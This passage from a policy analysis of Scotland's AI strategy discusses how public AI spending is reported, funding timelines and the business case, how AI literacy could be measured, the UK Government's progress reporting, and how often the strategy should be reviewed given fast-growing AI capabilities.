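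Public bodies spend much more than this on AI in other ways, such as Scottish Enterprise's £16 million for Chemify and the Scottish National Investment Bank's £35 million loan for the Lanarkshire data centres. But those bodies chose the projects themselves, and neither sum is a budget for the strategy. Anyone who wants to know what Scotland spends on AI has to collect figures from each body and count loans separately from grants, because loans are meant to be repaid.

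The government could solve this by publishing a single table every year showing how much each public body had spent on AI, what the money was for, and whether it was a grant, a loan or a purchase. MSPs could then see whether spending matched the strategy's aims. They can't now tell whether the government means to pay for a jobs panel, an accelerator and a data pilot with new money, or expects existing staff to do the work within current budgets.

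The committee asked for multi-year funding but accepted that this is difficult because of how the Scottish Government receives its own budget. Most of that budget comes from the UK Government, and MSPs approve spending one year at a time. Ministers can still publish plans for several years ahead, as they do for other services. Lochhead replied that the business case for AI Scotland would probably assess the options, but he did not promise the money.

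The timing weakens the reply. The business case is due by the end of March 2027, and MSPs normally pass the budget for the coming financial year in February or March. Unless officials finish early, a recommendation for more money would come too late for the main 2027–28 budget. Ministers could add money during the year, but the first full budget the business case could influence would be for 2028–29, the third of the strategy's five years.

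Short-term funding has already led to a gap of nearly five months between the two adoption programmes. Advisers on one-year contracts also have good reason to look for other jobs before the year ends.

The argument against a long commitment is that nobody knows yet which programmes work, and a guaranteed budget could keep a bad one going. Ministers could address both problems by setting aside three years of funding and releasing the money for the second and third years only after an evaluation. Programmes that had no effect would close, and their budgets would go to better ones.

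A good business case would make this kind of decision easier. UK public bodies normally use one to compare the costs, benefits and risks of several options, including doing very little. For AI Scotland, that would mean estimating how many firms would adopt AI without help, how many more would adopt it with help, and the cost per additional firm. The government has never published such an estimate for the strategy, and MSPs will still not have one if the business case deals only with AI Scotland's legal form.

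### What would "widespread literacy" mean?

The government wants "widespread literacy and confidence in engaging with AI" by 2031. It divides this into four parts: people should understand where services use AI and what it can do; people of every age and background should know how to engage with it; education should prepare young people for it; and public services should use it openly and fairly. None of the four has a starting figure or a target, so in 2031 no one could prove that the government had succeeded or failed.

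The fourth part needs a separate measure because it isn't about literacy. People could understand AI very well in a country whose public services used it secretly. Confidence should also be measured separately. Someone who learns that chatbots invent facts may become less confident in using them. That would be a success for a literacy course, but a government that measured only confidence would count it as a failure.

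A testable version would first specify what people ought to know. A survey could ask how to check a chatbot's answer, what personal information is unsafe to enter into one, which of several public services might use AI, and what someone can do if a computer makes an important decision about them. It should test people's knowledge rather than ask them to rate their own understanding, because those who rate it highly may be wrong.

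The format of the questions matters more than it might seem. Suppose the pass mark is three out of four. With true-or-false questions, someone who guessed every answer would pass 31% of the time. With four options for each question, a guesser would pass only 5% of the time:

4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ = 13/256 ≈ 5%

The government would then need a baseline and a target. If it tested a random sample of 2,000 adults in early 2027 and 40% passed, it might aim for 60% by 2031. Because it wants people of all backgrounds to benefit, it would also need a target for the gap between rich and poor areas. If 55% passed in the richest fifth of areas and 25% in the poorest, it could aim to halve the 30-point gap. These figures are invented to illustrate what such a survey could detect. The overall result would have a margin of error of about two points, so a 20-point rise would be obvious. Each fifth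 would contain only about 400 people, so the margin for a change in the gap would be about nine points. The survey could therefore detect a halving of the gap, but not a fall of five points.

The survey would have to reach people who rarely go online, so it could not be run on the web. The Scottish Household Survey already interviews thousands of people a year, and adding a few questions to it would be cheaper than starting a new survey. Some questions would need replacing as AI changed. Knowing how to check a chatbot's answer is useful in 2026, but by 2031 it may matter more to know how to limit what an AI agent can buy. Keeping half the questions the same would let the government track changes over time.

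Even a large rise wouldn't prove that the strategy had worked, because people also learn about AI by using it. The government could measure the effect of its courses by starting them in some areas a year before others and comparing the results.

The government could measure AI literacy now, publish the result and leave the target until the 2027 update. If it waits until its public engagement programme and new courses are well under way, it will no longer be able to measure where people started. Measuring a baseline also avoids the reasonable objections to numerical targets. Nobody can say with much confidence what a good result for 2031 would be, and managers chase targets. A target for course enrolments, for example, would produce a lot of people who had enrolled and learned nothing.

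Other outcomes would be easier to measure. Official surveys already track the share of firms using AI. The outcome for public data could be measured by how many days researchers wait between applying for records and getting access to them. The outcome for AI companies could be measured by how many are still based in Scotland five years after their first large investment.

### How the UK Government reports progress

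The UK Government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, is easier to check. It contains 50 recommendations, and the government responded to each. Some set numerical targets, such as expanding the public computing power available to researchers at least 20-fold by 2030. A year after publishing the plan, the government reviewed its progress and counted most of the 50 as delivered.

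This method is flawed because it gives publishing a document the same weight as building a supercomputer. Completing the list also wouldn't show whether the actions had worked, which is true of Scotland's ten key actions too. But a numbered list lets outsiders dispute particular items and makes it harder for a government to drop one quietly.

Scotland could do the same for its ten key actions on a single page, listing the minister responsible, the money spent, progress so far and the expected completion date for each. Publishing this page every six months would meet the promise of regular progress reports at almost no cost. It would also have shown by the autumn that the board and the champions were running late.

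### Are updates in 2027 and 2029 enough?

AI is likely to change a great deal between the two planned updates. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two, and would have grown about fivefold between the strategy's launch in March 2026 and early December.

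Scotland still doesn't need a new strategy every few months. METR's result is mostly about software, and much of what the strategy is trying to change moves far more slowly. Training a computing teacher takes years, and so does connecting the records of 32 councils. Trust can take even longer to build. In the 15 months to June 2026, the share of Scottish firms using AI rose from 20.5% to 34.8%. Over the same length of time, METR's rate would make the tasks that AI can handle about 18 times longer. Something other than the technology's abilities is clearly limiting firms, and rewriting the strategy more often wouldn't change that. It would also take up the time of officials who should be carrying the strategy out.

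Some parts of the plan can't wait two years for a review, though. Guidance written for chatbots that draft text for a person to check would be out of date once staff could hand a whole case to an AI agent. Training people for jobs that AI then takes over would waste their time and public money. Professor Schaffer suggested yearly reviews to MSPs, and AI is changing fast enough that these parts need at least that.

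The government could also agree in advance on events that would trigger an early review. In March 2026, 6.2% of the firms that were using AI, or weren't sure whether they were, said it had reduced their workforce. Ministers could decide now that if this figure doubled, the Future Jobs Panel must report within three months. That would let the government react to a sudden change before 2029 without changing its long-term aims, provided it had appointed the panel by then.
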